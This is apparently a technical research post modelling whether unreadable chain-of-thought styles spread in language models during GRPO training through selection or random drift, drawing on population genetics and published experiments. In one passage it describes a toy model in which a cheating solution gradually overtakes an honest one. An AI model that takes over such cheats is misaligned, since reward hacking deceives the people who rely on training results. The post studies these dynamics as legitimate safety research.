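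Huang and colleagues include this kind of sharing in their model, where a rollout's fitness depends on updates from the entire training set, including unrelated prompts. They also measure the connection between two rollouts by computing the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that would make that rollout more probable. If the inner product is positive, reinforcing one rollout also makes the other more probable. Among correct solutions to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, pairs of rollouts that used the same method had much more positive inner products than pairs that used different methods.

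The same measurement could show how widely an unreadable style is shared. We would take unreadable rollouts from unrelated prompts and test whether reinforcing one makes the others more likely, compared with readable rollouts from the same prompts. Similarly, in the toy model of training from the LessWrong post *Physics of RL*, general-purpose patterns can benefit from varied training environments only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the rest.

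Suppose instead that a style is confined to one prompt. Its population is only eight, but it also has very few generations, because a run that passes through its data twice, as those of Rad and colleagues did, updates on each prompt about twice. Drift can't carry a rare style to dominance in two steps of ordinary size. Combining the small population of a single prompt with the thousands of updates of a whole run would therefore be a mistake. A style limited to a subject such as geometry falls between these cases. Its population is the geometry rollouts, and its generations are the updates that contain geometry problems.

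In the runs of Rad and colleagues, n was probably 128. Their settings list a batch size of 16 and eight rollouts per prompt, and 16 prompts per update roughly fits two passes through 10,239 problems in 1,410 updates. With n = 128, the toy calculation puts a style with a 0.1-point disadvantage in the range where both selection and drift matter, but this result depends heavily on the assumed η of 0.1.

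### How large is η?

The η in the toy calculation is different from the optimizer's learning rate and has to be measured from how quickly behaviours spread. The learning rate, which Rad and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶, controls how far individual parameters move. How much a change in billions of parameters alters the frequency of a phrase depends on the optimizer, the architecture and the phrase itself. Reflection AI's method of fitting a constant to a completed run is one way to measure η, but its constant belongs to the version of the equation with the squared factor, so it can't directly replace η here.

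Drift takes on the order of N_e updates to make a rare style dominant, so for this to happen in a run of T updates, N_e can't be much larger than T. With n rollouts per update, η must therefore be at least about √(n/T). For 128 rollouts per update and 1,410 updates, this minimum is about 0.3. At that η, the style's disadvantage would have to be below about 0.1 percentage points for drift to outweigh selection.

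An η of 0.3 implies very fast learning. A style whose average reward was one standard deviation above the alternative's would go from 1% to 99% of rollouts in about 30 updates. Researchers could check whether anything spreads this fast by measuring how quickly a model picks up habits that the reward clearly favours, such as a required answer format.

The accuracy results of Rad and colleagues allow a very rough estimate of η. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 20.8% over 1,410 updates, an increase of 0.58 in log-odds. The average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones was around 2.7 during that time. If we treat correctness as a single style shared across all problems, η is about 0.00015, roughly two thousand times too small for drift to matter in a run of that length.

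This is probably a serious underestimate for a verbal habit. Learning to solve new programming problems is hard, whereas a model may need only a slight adjustment to use an occasional phrase more often. Many groups in that run must also have had no effect because they contained no successes. But even if a phrase spread a hundred times as readily, η would be 0.015, N_e would be about 570,000, and the phrase could not become dominant by drift within 1,410 updates.

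Small steps also slow selection. With η = 0.1, a 0.1-point disadvantage takes about 5,000 updates to reduce the odds of a rare style by a factor of 2.7. The table gives the outcome of an indefinitely long run, but real training may stop well before selection removes the style or drift spreads it.

### Random walks in log-odds

The toy model assumes that updates act directly on frequency. This is true of natural gradient ascent, but ordinary GRPO acts on scores that the softmax then converts into probabilities. For a style that doesn't affect reward, the average change in log-odds is zero, so log-odds, not frequency, follows an unbiased random walk. This makes a large difference for rare styles.

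Suppose a style starts at a frequency of 1% and its log-odds go up or down by one with equal probability. Its frequency becomes either 2.7% or 0.37%, so the average rises to 1.5% even though neither direction is more likely. From 99%, the same steps would lower the average to 98.5%.

If small steps of this kind continue, a neutral style that starts at 1% has about a one in three chance of reaching 99% before it falls to 0.01%, compared with about one in a hundred in the Wright–Fisher model. This weakens the earlier conclusion that drift alone cannot raise the average frequency of a rare trait. But the walk may be extremely slow, because very few rollouts contain a rare style, which reduces the noise in its log-odds.

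The ratio nδ/(ησ) still measures the strength of selection relative to chance, but η is now the step size in log-odds. Weak selection has a larger effect here because the style's log-odds have to change a lot. A ratio of 0.16, which hardly changed the outcome in the Wright–Fisher version, lowers the chance of reaching 99% before 0.01% from 33% to about 4%. At a ratio of 10.2, the chance is again negligible.

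Random variation in the prompts can also move a style's log-odds, even when no rollout in the batch contains that style. Huang and colleagues separate this noise from the noise caused by sampling rollouts. A batch of prompts may favour a style by accident, for instance by strengthening related vocabulary, and the next batch may do the opposite. In their equations, prompt noise changes a rollout's probability in proportion to that probability, so its effect on the logarithm does not shrink as the rollout becomes rarer.

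In biology, this corresponds to an environment that keeps changing which variants it favours. Kimura's classical result assumes constant selection, as *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* explains. When selection fluctuates at random, rare variants can do better than the formula predicts (*Genotype by random environmental interactions gives an advantage to non-favored minor alleles*). If training has much noise of this kind, the N_e of n/η² is too high, and chance has more influence than the table suggests. Estimating η from accuracy would not reveal this, because the estimate measures only the average response to reward.

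### Lost styles can return

Kimura's formula assumes that a variant which disappears never returns. Rad and colleagues similarly assume that training can't create a reasoning mode that starts with zero probability, though it can strengthen a very rare one. But *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that a softmax never gives any option a probability of exactly zero. Even after an odd phrase has vanished from the rollouts, the network can produce it again, or produce another equally odd one.

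Some training methods encourage variation. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping the model's choices varied, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* identifies it with mutation in the evolutionary equations. A KL penalty has a related effect in the model of Rad and colleagues, where it maintains a mixture of correct and wrong answers indefinitely.

Each time an unreadable style appears, it has another chance to spread. If new styles appeared hundreds of times during a run and each had enough updates to take over, a fixation probability of 0.0085 per attempt would make at least one takeover likely. At three in ten billion, a takeover would remain very unlikely even after hundreds of attempts. Predicting how common unreadable reasoning should become therefore requires knowing how often new unreadable styles appear, as well as δ and η.

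## Do models drift towards one option when rewards are equal?

Chance has the most influence on which option a model ends up favouring when the options earn about the same reward. The clearest example is a problem with several correct solutions, because a checker that tests only for correctness gives them all the same score. Theory and experiments both suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty usually leaves a model with one dominant solution. It is less clear whether that solution becomes dominant by luck or is nearly always the one that was most common at the start. A rare unreadable style has some chance of spreading if the outcome depends on luck, but almost none if the most common solution nearly always wins.

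### A proof that one option takes over

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse a simple learner that repeatedly chooses from a short list. Several good options earn a reward of 1 and one bad option earns 0. Each option has its own score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They prove that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, the learner converges with probability one to choosing a single good option 100% of the time. The theorem covers GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that here makes one attempt at a time and strengthens it in proportion to its reward.

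The proof first shows that the bad option's score can only fall, so the learner eventually almost never chooses it. Among the good options, the most common one appears in the most rewarded attempts, so its score rises fastest on average. An exact tie doesn't last, because the sampled attempts favour one option or another by chance. The last part of the proof tracks the odds against the leading option. If these odds shrink on average at every step, a standard theorem about random processes implies that they settle at some value, and the only value they can settle at is zero.

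One intermediate step, that each rival's odds against the leader fall on average, is wrong as written, because at an exact tie they rise. For example, if odds of 1 are equally likely to double or halve, their expected value is 1.25. The conclusion still holds for GRPO with two good options. Every group that contains both successes and failures pushes the log-odds away from the tie on average, and this push doesn't fade as the lead grows. A random walk with such a push eventually leaves the tie for good.

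The theorem doesn't predict which option wins. Luck can break a tie, and feedback then widens the lead.

A KL penalty changes the result. Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with a penalty towards the starting model settles on a final set of probabilities, the good options keep their starting proportions relative to one another. Once the probabilities settle, the effects of the reward and the penalty cancel out. The penalty's effect depends on the ratio of an option's current probability to its starting probability, so this ratio must be the same for all options with equal rewards. If 1% of the successful attempts were unreadable at the start, 1% would still be unreadable at the end. This result doesn't show that training will settle, and it doesn't cover GRPO.

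### Two accounts of GRPO

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, argue that GRPO is neutral among correct solutions. In their analysis, all correct solutions get the same advantage, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two stays the same on average. But each update uses a limited batch of attempts, which adds Wright–Fisher noise and changes the ratio at random. Nothing restores the ratio, so the language model eventually settles on one solution or a small set of them.

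They contrast GRPO with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. Under STaR, a correct solution that the model produces slightly more often than others makes up more of the training data, so the model learns to produce it even more often. Noise has little effect on the outcome.

Rad and colleagues find this kind of feedback in GRPO itself. In their equations for the average update, correct solutions never overtake one another, however small the gap between them, and the one the model used most at the start eventually takes over.

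The disagreement comes from how an update changes probabilities. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 37.5% of its attempts and by method B in 12.5%, and fails in the other half. A typical group of eight attempts contains three successes with A, one success with B and four failures. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. With a step size η of 0.1, an ordinary gradient step adds 0.1 × 3/8 = 0.0375 to the score of A and 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125 to the score of B. Both methods earn the same reward, but the odds of A against B rise by about 2.5% only because A appeared more often.

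Natural gradient ascent divides each option's push by its current probability. A then gets 0.0375/0.375 = 0.1 and B gets 0.0125/0.125 = 0.1, so their odds don't change. The odds move only when a group happens to contain more or fewer attempts with A than expected. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume this kind of update, while Rad and colleagues derive theirs from the ordinary gradient and note in a footnote that under the natural gradient, only sampling noise would move the correct solutions in their model too.

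Standard GRPO uses the ordinary gradient, which favours the account with feedback. But both models give every option its own score, whereas options in a neural network share parameters. Both also leave out Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter and so could weaken the link between how often an option appears and how far its probability moves.

### When the feedback disappears

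The research group Geodesic analyses a similar toy model in a LessWrong post and derives a simple formula for the feedback. If options a and b share the highest reward, and π is the probability of each, then

rate of change of ln(π_a/π_b) = η · (highest reward − average reward) · (π_a − π_b).

The last factor is a's lead over b. The factor before it is positive only if the model sometimes chooses a worse option, so if every option earned the same reward, a lead would not grow by itself.

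This condition matters because readability isn't a solution method. Suppose that readable and unreadable attempts each succeed half the time. Neither style then earns more than the average reward, so neither gains from being common. Because style has no effect on reward in this case, its log-odds follow an unbiased random walk, as described earlier. The feedback would apply if the model learned a style as part of a particular successful method. The readable and unreadable versions of that method would then both do better than the failed attempts, and the more common version would gain more.

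The table compares the possible outcomes for an unreadable style that has no effect on reward and starts at 1%.

| Assumption | What happens to the style |
| --- | --- |
| Natural gradient, with sampling noise | It takes over in about 1% of runs and disappears from the rest |
| Ordinary gradient, style tied to a successful method | It disappears from practically every run |
| Ordinary gradient, style unrelated to success | Its log-odds wander, with about a one in three chance of reaching 99% before 0.01% |
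| REINFORCE with a KL penalty, if training settles | It stays at 1% of successful attempts |

The second row assumes small steps. With groups of eight samples, half of them successes, and η = 0.1, the unreadable style would have to appear in 368 more successes than the readable style to become equally likely. It starts out in only one of every hundred successes, so after 80 such groups its odds would on average have fallen by a factor of about 50.

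However, feedback can favour odd wording if readable writing is divided among many alternatives. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a correct option's share grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares of all the correct options. Suppose that at some point in its reasoning a model can write any of 97 sensible phrases, each with a probability of 1%, or one odd phrase with a probability of 3%, and all of them lead to a correct answer. The threshold is 97 × 0.01² + 0.03² = 0.0106, so the odd phrase, at 0.03, grows and the sensible phrases, at 0.01 each, shrink. In a real network, strengthening one sensible phrase would probably strengthen similar ones too, so the sensible phrases might behave more like a single option with a large share.

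A common option can also gain on a rarer one with a higher reward for a while. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an honest solution works 80% of the time and a cheat always works. If the cheat starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first, because the change in an option's score depends on its probability as well as its advantage. Once the honest solution is common, its reward is no longer much above average, and the cheat gradually takes over. Similarly, an unreadable style that slightly improved reward could spread little until the model could do the task in readable prose, and then spread late in training by selection alone.

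### Experiments on language models

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested whether real models lose solutions in this way. They built ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions. In one of its five domains, the model has to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. In another, it has to combine given numbers into an expression with a given value. The checker identifies which solution the model found as well as whether it is correct. To measure diversity, d'Aliberti and colleagues calculate the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

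They trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters for 3,072 updates, with 16 attempts at one problem per update and five random seeds per setting. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-3B, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons (three training algorithms in each of the five domains). Under GRPO and a close variant, Dr. GRPO, average diversity fell by about 99% in the smallest model and by 51–65% in the two larger ones. Diversity sometimes fell even as accuracy improved.

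These results show that small networks often collapse towards one solution, but both accounts predict this collapse. d'Aliberti and colleagues favour the feedback account and add that a solution is hard to recover once it becomes rare. A solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 samples, and its average gradient shrinks as its probability falls.

Larger groups should slow a collapse caused by sampling noise, so changing the group size is a possible test for drift. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 24 for the smallest model, final diversity was 0.008 instead of 0.004, and no domain changed clearly. This is only weak evidence against drift, because runs at both sizes ended with almost no diversity, and the larger groups could have delayed the collapse without preventing it.

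The effect of a KL penalty varied between the two domains. In meal planning, diversity was about 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training with the strongest penalty tested. This is close to what Dang and colleagues would predict, although their theorem covers a different algorithm. In algebra, the model trained with the same penalty could solve only 21% of problems within eight attempts.

Lochab, Li and Zhang proposed another remedy in 2026, uniform-correct policy optimization, which redistributes credit among the correct answers in a group to make their probabilities more even. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried it on the smallest model without tuning its settings for their benchmark, and average diversity rose by no more than 0.02 compared with Dr. GRPO. The method can directly strengthen only solutions that appear in the current group, so it may fail to restore a solution that the model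 has almost stopped producing.

Much larger models can also concentrate on a few solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of 128 of the harder graph problems, and 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring. The test covered only the finished model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration. Dang and colleagues found that diversity can collapse earlier, while a model is still learning from example solutions. After long training on such examples, Gemma-2-2B gave most of its probability to a single line of reasoning on each grade-school mathematics problem. If feedback favours whatever is common when reinforcement learning begins, this earlier stage could determine much of the outcome.

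None of these experiments measured whether reasoning was readable. D'Aliberti and colleagues trained models that wrote short final answers without a chain of thought, so those results are about the choice of solution and provide little evidence about the style of the reasoning.

### Training on random rewards

Random rewards remove the feedback as well as the selection, because no option can beat the average reward. Only noise should then move the model. Accuracy barely changed in the coin-flip runs of Rad and colleagues, and someone could test for drift by comparing the reasoning in those runs.

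Clipping, the limit that many versions of GRPO place on how far a token's probability can move, could complicate such a test. Suppose the algorithm stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by 20% in the direction of the push. A token with a probability of 90% reaches this limit at 72% on the way down, but can never reach it on the way up, because that would require a probability of 108%. Coin-flip rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cuts off only the downward pushes on this token. Common tokens could therefore gain at the expense of rare ones, even though the rewards are random.

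Clipping causes this bias only if the algorithm makes more than one update from the same rollouts. d'Aliberti and colleagues used each rollout once, so clipping is unlikely to explain the collapse in their experiments. Clipping would also tend to suppress rare wording, so it doesn't explain well how nonsense that starts out rare could spread.

### Do repeated runs end on different options?

The most direct way to separate chance from systematic feedback is to train the same starting model many times with different random seeds. In the earlier example, method A accounts for three-quarters of the successful attempts. If training favors neither method, the model should settle on A in about 75% of runs and on B in the rest. If feedback outweighs chance and the steps are small, it should settle on A almost every time.

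Geodesic ran a simulation of this kind with two equally good options and one worse option. Twenty runs from the same starting point ended with different mixtures of the two good options, and the spread was smaller with larger batches and smaller steps. However, the two good options began with equal probabilities. Noise has to break an exact tie under either account, so this simulation can't distinguish between the two accounts.

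For language models, no one seems to have counted how many runs settle on each option. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained five seeds per setting, but they report average diversity, not which solution each run settled on. Geodesic lists the spread of outcomes across real training runs as an open question.

One ModeBench result suggests that luck can have a lasting effect. In the Python domain, a model has to write a short function that returns a factor of each of four given numbers, excluding 1 and the number itself. All five Dr. GRPO runs of the smallest model ended up repeating a single answer to each problem. Two of these runs differed only in their random seed, but one solved every test problem and the other solved 17%. The average over all five runs was 34%, which is what we would expect if the other three also solved 17%.

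These options were not equally good, so this isn't neutral drift. Most runs apparently settled on much worse answers than another run found. Only 1.5% of the groups in the Python runs contained both a correct and an incorrect answer, and the other groups gave the model nothing to learn from. A run that had settled on a poor answer therefore had very few chances to correct it.

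## How do group size, rare rewards and long tasks change the balance?

In the toy model of a training update, the balance between selection and chance depends on nδ/(ησ), where n is the number of rollouts per update, δ is how much unreadable reasoning lowers the success rate, η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Larger groups can raise n, rare rewards change δ and σ, and long tasks spread one reward over more text. The calculations below extend this untested toy model. Unless stated otherwise, they assume a step size of 0.1 and an unreadable style that the language model uses across many prompts. The published experiments mostly measured accuracy, so they test the calculations only indirectly.

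### How often a group changes the model

Under GRPO, the reward changes the model only when a group contains both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability q, all G rollouts succeed with probability q^G and all fail with probability (1 − q)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G.

| Pass rate q | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
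| 50% | 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 7.7% | 47% | 99% |

The formula is symmetrical, so it gives the same results for a problem the model solves 99% of the time as for one it solves 1% of the time.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the problems would produce no update with groups of eight, falling to 17% with groups of 64. They assume that the 11.2% of problems the model solved never or always would produce no update at any group size. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem has a better than even chance of failing it 64 times in a row.

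### Larger groups with more rollouts

If a developer samples 64 prompts per update and raises the group size from 8 to 64, the number of rollouts per update rises from 512 to 4,096. For a style that lowers a 50% pass rate by 0.1 percentage points, N_e|s| also rises eightfold, from 10 to 82, if the step size stays the same. Selection against the style was already reliable with groups of 8 and is more reliable with groups of 64.

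Developers often raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three rules for doing this in *IsoCompute Playbook* and got the best results by raising the learning rate with the square root of the number of rollouts. If η scales this way, the toy model's N_e of n/η² stays constant. Selection still gets stronger because the steps are larger, so N_e|s| rises with √n, and an eightfold larger batch raises it only 2.8-fold.

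The Adam optimizer could remove even that gain. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which shrinks as the batch grows when most of the gradient is noise. The effective η would then rise in proportion to n, leaving N_e|s| unchanged. Predicting the effect of a larger batch therefore requires measuring how fast behaviours spread at each setting, as well as counting rollouts.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-fold increase in group size. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates and continued its training, once with groups of 16 and once with groups of 512. With groups of 16, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 after 134 more hours. With groups of 512, the score reached 62.9 after 123 hours and was still rising at 174 hours.

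This comparison doesn't isolate group size. The number of prompts per update fell from 512 in the small-group runs to 128 in the large-group runs, while the number of rollouts per update rose from 8,192 to 65,536. Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate by the square-root rule. Better estimates from the larger batch could explain the improvement, even if comparing 512 attempts at the same problem has no special benefit.

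Their simulation bears more directly on drift. It had a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct and earned the same reward. When each update used only a few sampled tokens, some correct tokens lost probability even though they were no worse than the others. With very large samples, these losses disappeared. Liu and colleagues explain that a correct token that happens to be missing from the sample can lose probability when the update raises others. A readable phrase could lose ground in the same way. However, the simulation used a single prompt, so a larger group was also a larger batch.

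### Larger groups with the same number of rollouts

A developer can also enlarge the groups and sample fewer prompts, which leaves n unchanged. For Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the toy model gives an exact answer. Each rollout's reward is part of the group average that the algorithm subtracts from it. This shrinks both the average push on a style and the variance of that push by a factor of (G − 1)/G. The factor cancels, leaving

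N_e|s| = nδ/(ησ²).

Group size doesn't appear in this formula, so 64 groups of 8 and 8 groups of 64 give the same balance between selection and chance. With the division by the standard deviation, group size changes the balance by less than 10% on problems with a 50% pass rate, but by more on very hard problems.

This calculation leaves out the noise from the choice of prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, include it in a formula for the expected squared error of the gradient. With B prompts and G rollouts per prompt, the error is

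c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

The constant c₁ measures how much the ideal update differs from one prompt to another. The constants c₂ and c₃ measure the noise among rollouts on the same prompt, with c₃ covering the error from estimating the average reward from a small group. If the total number of rollouts N = BG is fixed, the formula becomes (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1))/N. Larger groups reduce the last term but increase the first, because the batch contains fewer prompts. The error is smallest at G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁), which is 16 if c₃ is 225 times c₁. The formula refines an earlier one from *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

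Beyond that point, enlarging the groups at a fixed budget adds noise. A style could then become more or less common because a batch happened to contain many geometry problems. But the formula sums the error over all the model's parameters, while readability depends only on the error in the directions that affect it, so the best group size for accuracy could be far from the one that best preserves readable text.

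*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also concludes, from a theoretical bound, that a fixed compute budget is better used for more prompts than for more rollouts per prompt, if every rollout takes the same amount of compute. Long prompts shift the balance towards more rollouts per prompt, because the software can process a prompt once and reuse the work for every rollout in its group.

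In experiments with a fixed number of rollouts, accuracy doesn't consistently rise or fall with group size. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on ten benchmarks. Average accuracy was 40.8% with groups of 4, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. Their method, which adjusts the group size during training, reached 45.1%. Their formula has a single best group size, so it can't easily explain why 32 did worse than both 16 and 64, though differences of two or three points may be mostly luck.

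In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and split 128 rollouts into groups of different sizes. Without prompt filtering, the model solved 18.8% of puzzles with groups of 2, 24.2% with groups of 4 and 15.6% with groups of 16.

Cheng and colleagues tested this more systematically, using about 120,000 GPU-hours to vary the group size, the number of prompts per update and the number of updates. On problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, the best group size rose with the total budget and levelled off at 512, with no further gain even at 2,048. On harder problems it levelled off at a smaller size, because large groups use many rollouts on problems that the model still can't solve.

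Even when the number of rollouts per update was fixed, larger groups still became the better choice on the easier problems as training got longer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve the problems, more attempts at each one help more than a wider range of problems, and that using many problems per update leads to overfitting when training repeats the same data. At the same total compute, larger groups also produced more even progress across problems, apparently because they reduced interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. Group size can therefore affect accuracy for reasons largely unrelated to whether a harmless phrase spreads by chance.

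At the other extreme, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, trained several models with groups of only two rollouts. The model then learns from a group only if one rollout succeeds and the other fails. On average, these models reached 98.1% of the performance of models trained with groups of 16, using 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. Wu and colleagues argue that noise depends on the number of rollouts in the whole batch, so a developer can compensate for smaller groups by sampling more prompts, and the toy model gives the same result.

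Small groups might still do badly on very hard problems, but the evidence is mixed. After training on the MATH dataset with groups of two, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 47% of problems from the 2025 AIME competition within 32 attempts, compared with 56% after training with groups of 16. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with groups of two, solving 39% compared with 34% with groups of 16.

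These results make group size a poor test of the drift hypothesis unless the experiment controls the total number of rollouts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), for example, found that the training objective fluctuated less as the group size rose from 2 to 8. If the number of prompts stayed the same, the batch also grew, and a larger batch would be expected to produce the same reduction. A better test would double the group size and halve the number of prompts in one set of runs, double both in another, and compare how much reasoning style varied between random seeds.

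### When successes are rare

The effect of rare rewards depends on how unreadable reasoning does its damage. Suppose that it makes the model lose its place once in every 500 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. It then reduces the success rate by a fixed fraction c = 0.2%, whatever the difficulty of the problem. The loss in percentage points is δ = cq, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)), so

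δ/σ = c√(q/(1 − q)).

The strength of selection, |s|, equals c at a 50% pass rate and about 0.1c at a 1% pass rate. With 512 rollouts per update and groups large enough to be nearly always mixed, this drop in pass rate lowers N_e|s| from about 10 to about 1. The chance that an unreadable style starting at 1% of rollouts takes over would then rise from about three in ten billion to 0.3%.

When groups are smaller, more of them contain only failures. Those groups produce neither selection nor random change, so the whole process slows down. Bay and Yearick prove a result that lets us calculate by how much. Each rollout has a direction in which an update would make it more probable. GRPO's update from one prompt equals the average direction for successful rollouts minus the average for failed ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Replacing the two average directions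 with the shares of unreadable rollouts among successes and failures gives the following results for a pass rate of 1%.

| Group size | Mixed groups | Selection coefficient | N_e | N_e\|s\| |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% | −0.000002 | 2.6 million | 5.2 |
| 8 | 7.7% | −0.000005 | 660,000 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.000013 | 110,000 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 99% | −0.000020 | 51,000 | 1.0 |

All four rows have 512 rollouts per update. Chance has less influence relative to selection when groups are smaller, because GRPO then gives smaller advantages to successes on hard problems. A lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success in a very large group gets about 10. Smaller advantages lead to smaller steps, which average out more noise. If the developer raised the learning rate to make selection equally fast in every row, the groups of two would have the lowest N_e|s|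 instead of the highest.

The N_e column matters more for a real run. With groups of eight, drift would take hundreds of thousands of updates to make a rare style dominant. Rare rewards increase the influence of chance over the long run, but they also leave much less time for that influence to have an effect.

Much of the tenfold loss of selection comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, N_e|s| equals nδ/(ησ²). For δ = cq this is nc/(η(1 − q)), which falls only by half as the pass rate drops from 50% to 1%. Wu and colleagues show that GRPO with groups of two behaves similarly, because the expected advantage is no longer divided by √(q(1 − q)). If the toy model is right, style should vary more in training on very hard problems under GRPO with large groups than under Dr. GRPO, as long as both use the same step size.

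A typical dataset also contains easier problems, which would still select against a style that appears on every problem. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% supplied only 17% of the total update under GRPO and 14% under Dr. GRPO. Rare rewards should therefore matter most when nearly the whole dataset is very hard, or when the model uses the unreadable style only on hard problems.

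### When failures are rare

Unreadable reasoning may instead make existing mistakes slightly more common. If it raises the failure rate by a fraction c, then δ = c(1 − q) and

δ/σ = c√((1 − q)/q).

If unreadable reasoning instead makes failure 0.2% more likely, selection is strong on hard problems and weakens as the model masters them. At a pass rate of 99%, δ/σ is again about a tenth of its value at 50%, because the model fails too rarely for the difference to have much effect on training.

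Under the earlier assumption that nonsense ruins one in every 500 otherwise successful attempts, selection would instead get stronger at high pass rates as the model improved. The ratio δ/σ at a 99% pass rate is about ten times its value at 50%, because only about 1% of attempts fail for other reasons and an extra 0.2 percentage points of failures stand out more clearly.

The difference matters because pass rates usually rise during training, which would weaken selection near the end only if unreadable reasoning multiplies existing errors. To test this, researchers could compare readable and unreadable rollouts on the same problems at several stages of training and check whether the gap in success rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining failures.

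In both versions, groups become silent when the model solves a problem almost every time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of silent groups rose towards 100% as training continued. Silent groups slow both drift and selection, so the model's mastering the training problems doesn't by itself explain a late increase in unreadable text.

### What happens in silent groups

Silent groups produce no update from the reward, but a KL penalty or an entropy bonus can still change the model. Wang and colleagues measured this by sorting prompts by how much rewards varied within each group. The reward gradient grew with that variation, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same for every prompt. These terms therefore supplied most of the update where rewards barely varied.

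An entropy bonus could therefore produce strange text without any drift. Cheng and colleagues report that on hard problems an entropy bonus alone could make the randomness and length of responses grow out of control. Adding a KL penalty delayed or prevented some of this instability, but training was most stable without either term. If gibberish appears in a run with an entropy bonus and mostly silent groups, the bonus is a more direct explanation than chance, and turning it off would test this.

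### Dynamic sampling

Many developers replace groups that produce no gradient. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards any prompt whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The paper's reason was that more and more prompts reached 100% accuracy as training continued, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier.

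In the toy model, dynamic sampling speeds up selection and drift by the same factor. With a 1% pass rate and groups of eight, only one group in 13 is mixed, so filling the batch with mixed groups makes both 13 times as large per update. N_e falls from 660,000 to about 51,000, while N_e|s| stays at 3.5. The developer has to generate 13 times as many rollouts for each update, so drift per rollout doesn't change. But over a fixed number of updates, much more drift accumulates with dynamic sampling.

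Harder problems take more attempts to produce both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes about ten attempts on average at a 10% pass rate and about 100 at 1%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling improved performance fastest on the hardest quarter of problems but required 3.5 times as many samples. Liu and colleagues found that 41% of samples passed the filter with groups of 16, compared with 62% with groups of 512. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes giving hard questions more rollouts from the start, because a question that needs ten attempts gets no update from a group of eight.

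*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that dynamic sampling also amplifies the average penalty on wrong answers more than the average reward for correct ones when problems are hard. A correct rollout on a hard problem is almost always grouped with wrong ones, so the filter hardly changes its average advantage. A wrong rollout is usually in a group where every rollout fails, so it gets no penalty. With a 1% pass rate and groups of eight, removing those groups makes the average penalty about 15 times as large.

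This asymmetry doesn't favour either style on average if successes and failures contain the same share of unreadable text, but it could matter if the model tends to write unreadably when it is struggling. Training on most failures would then make unreadable text less likely, and dynamic sampling would include more of those failures in each update.

### One reward for a long task

An agent that repairs a program may spend dozens of turns reading files, running tests and editing code before it receives a single reward. Every turn gets the same advantage, however little it affected the result.

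Suppose that a task has H turns and that the model writes each turn in an unreadable style with the same probability, independently of the others. If every turn were unreadable, the success rate would fall by Δ in total, so each turn contributes Δ/H. The average push from a whole rollout adds up the effects of H turns and remains proportional to Δ. The noise also adds up over H turns, which makes its variance H times as large. The effective population size becomes n/(η²H), and

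N_e|s| = nΔ/(ησH).

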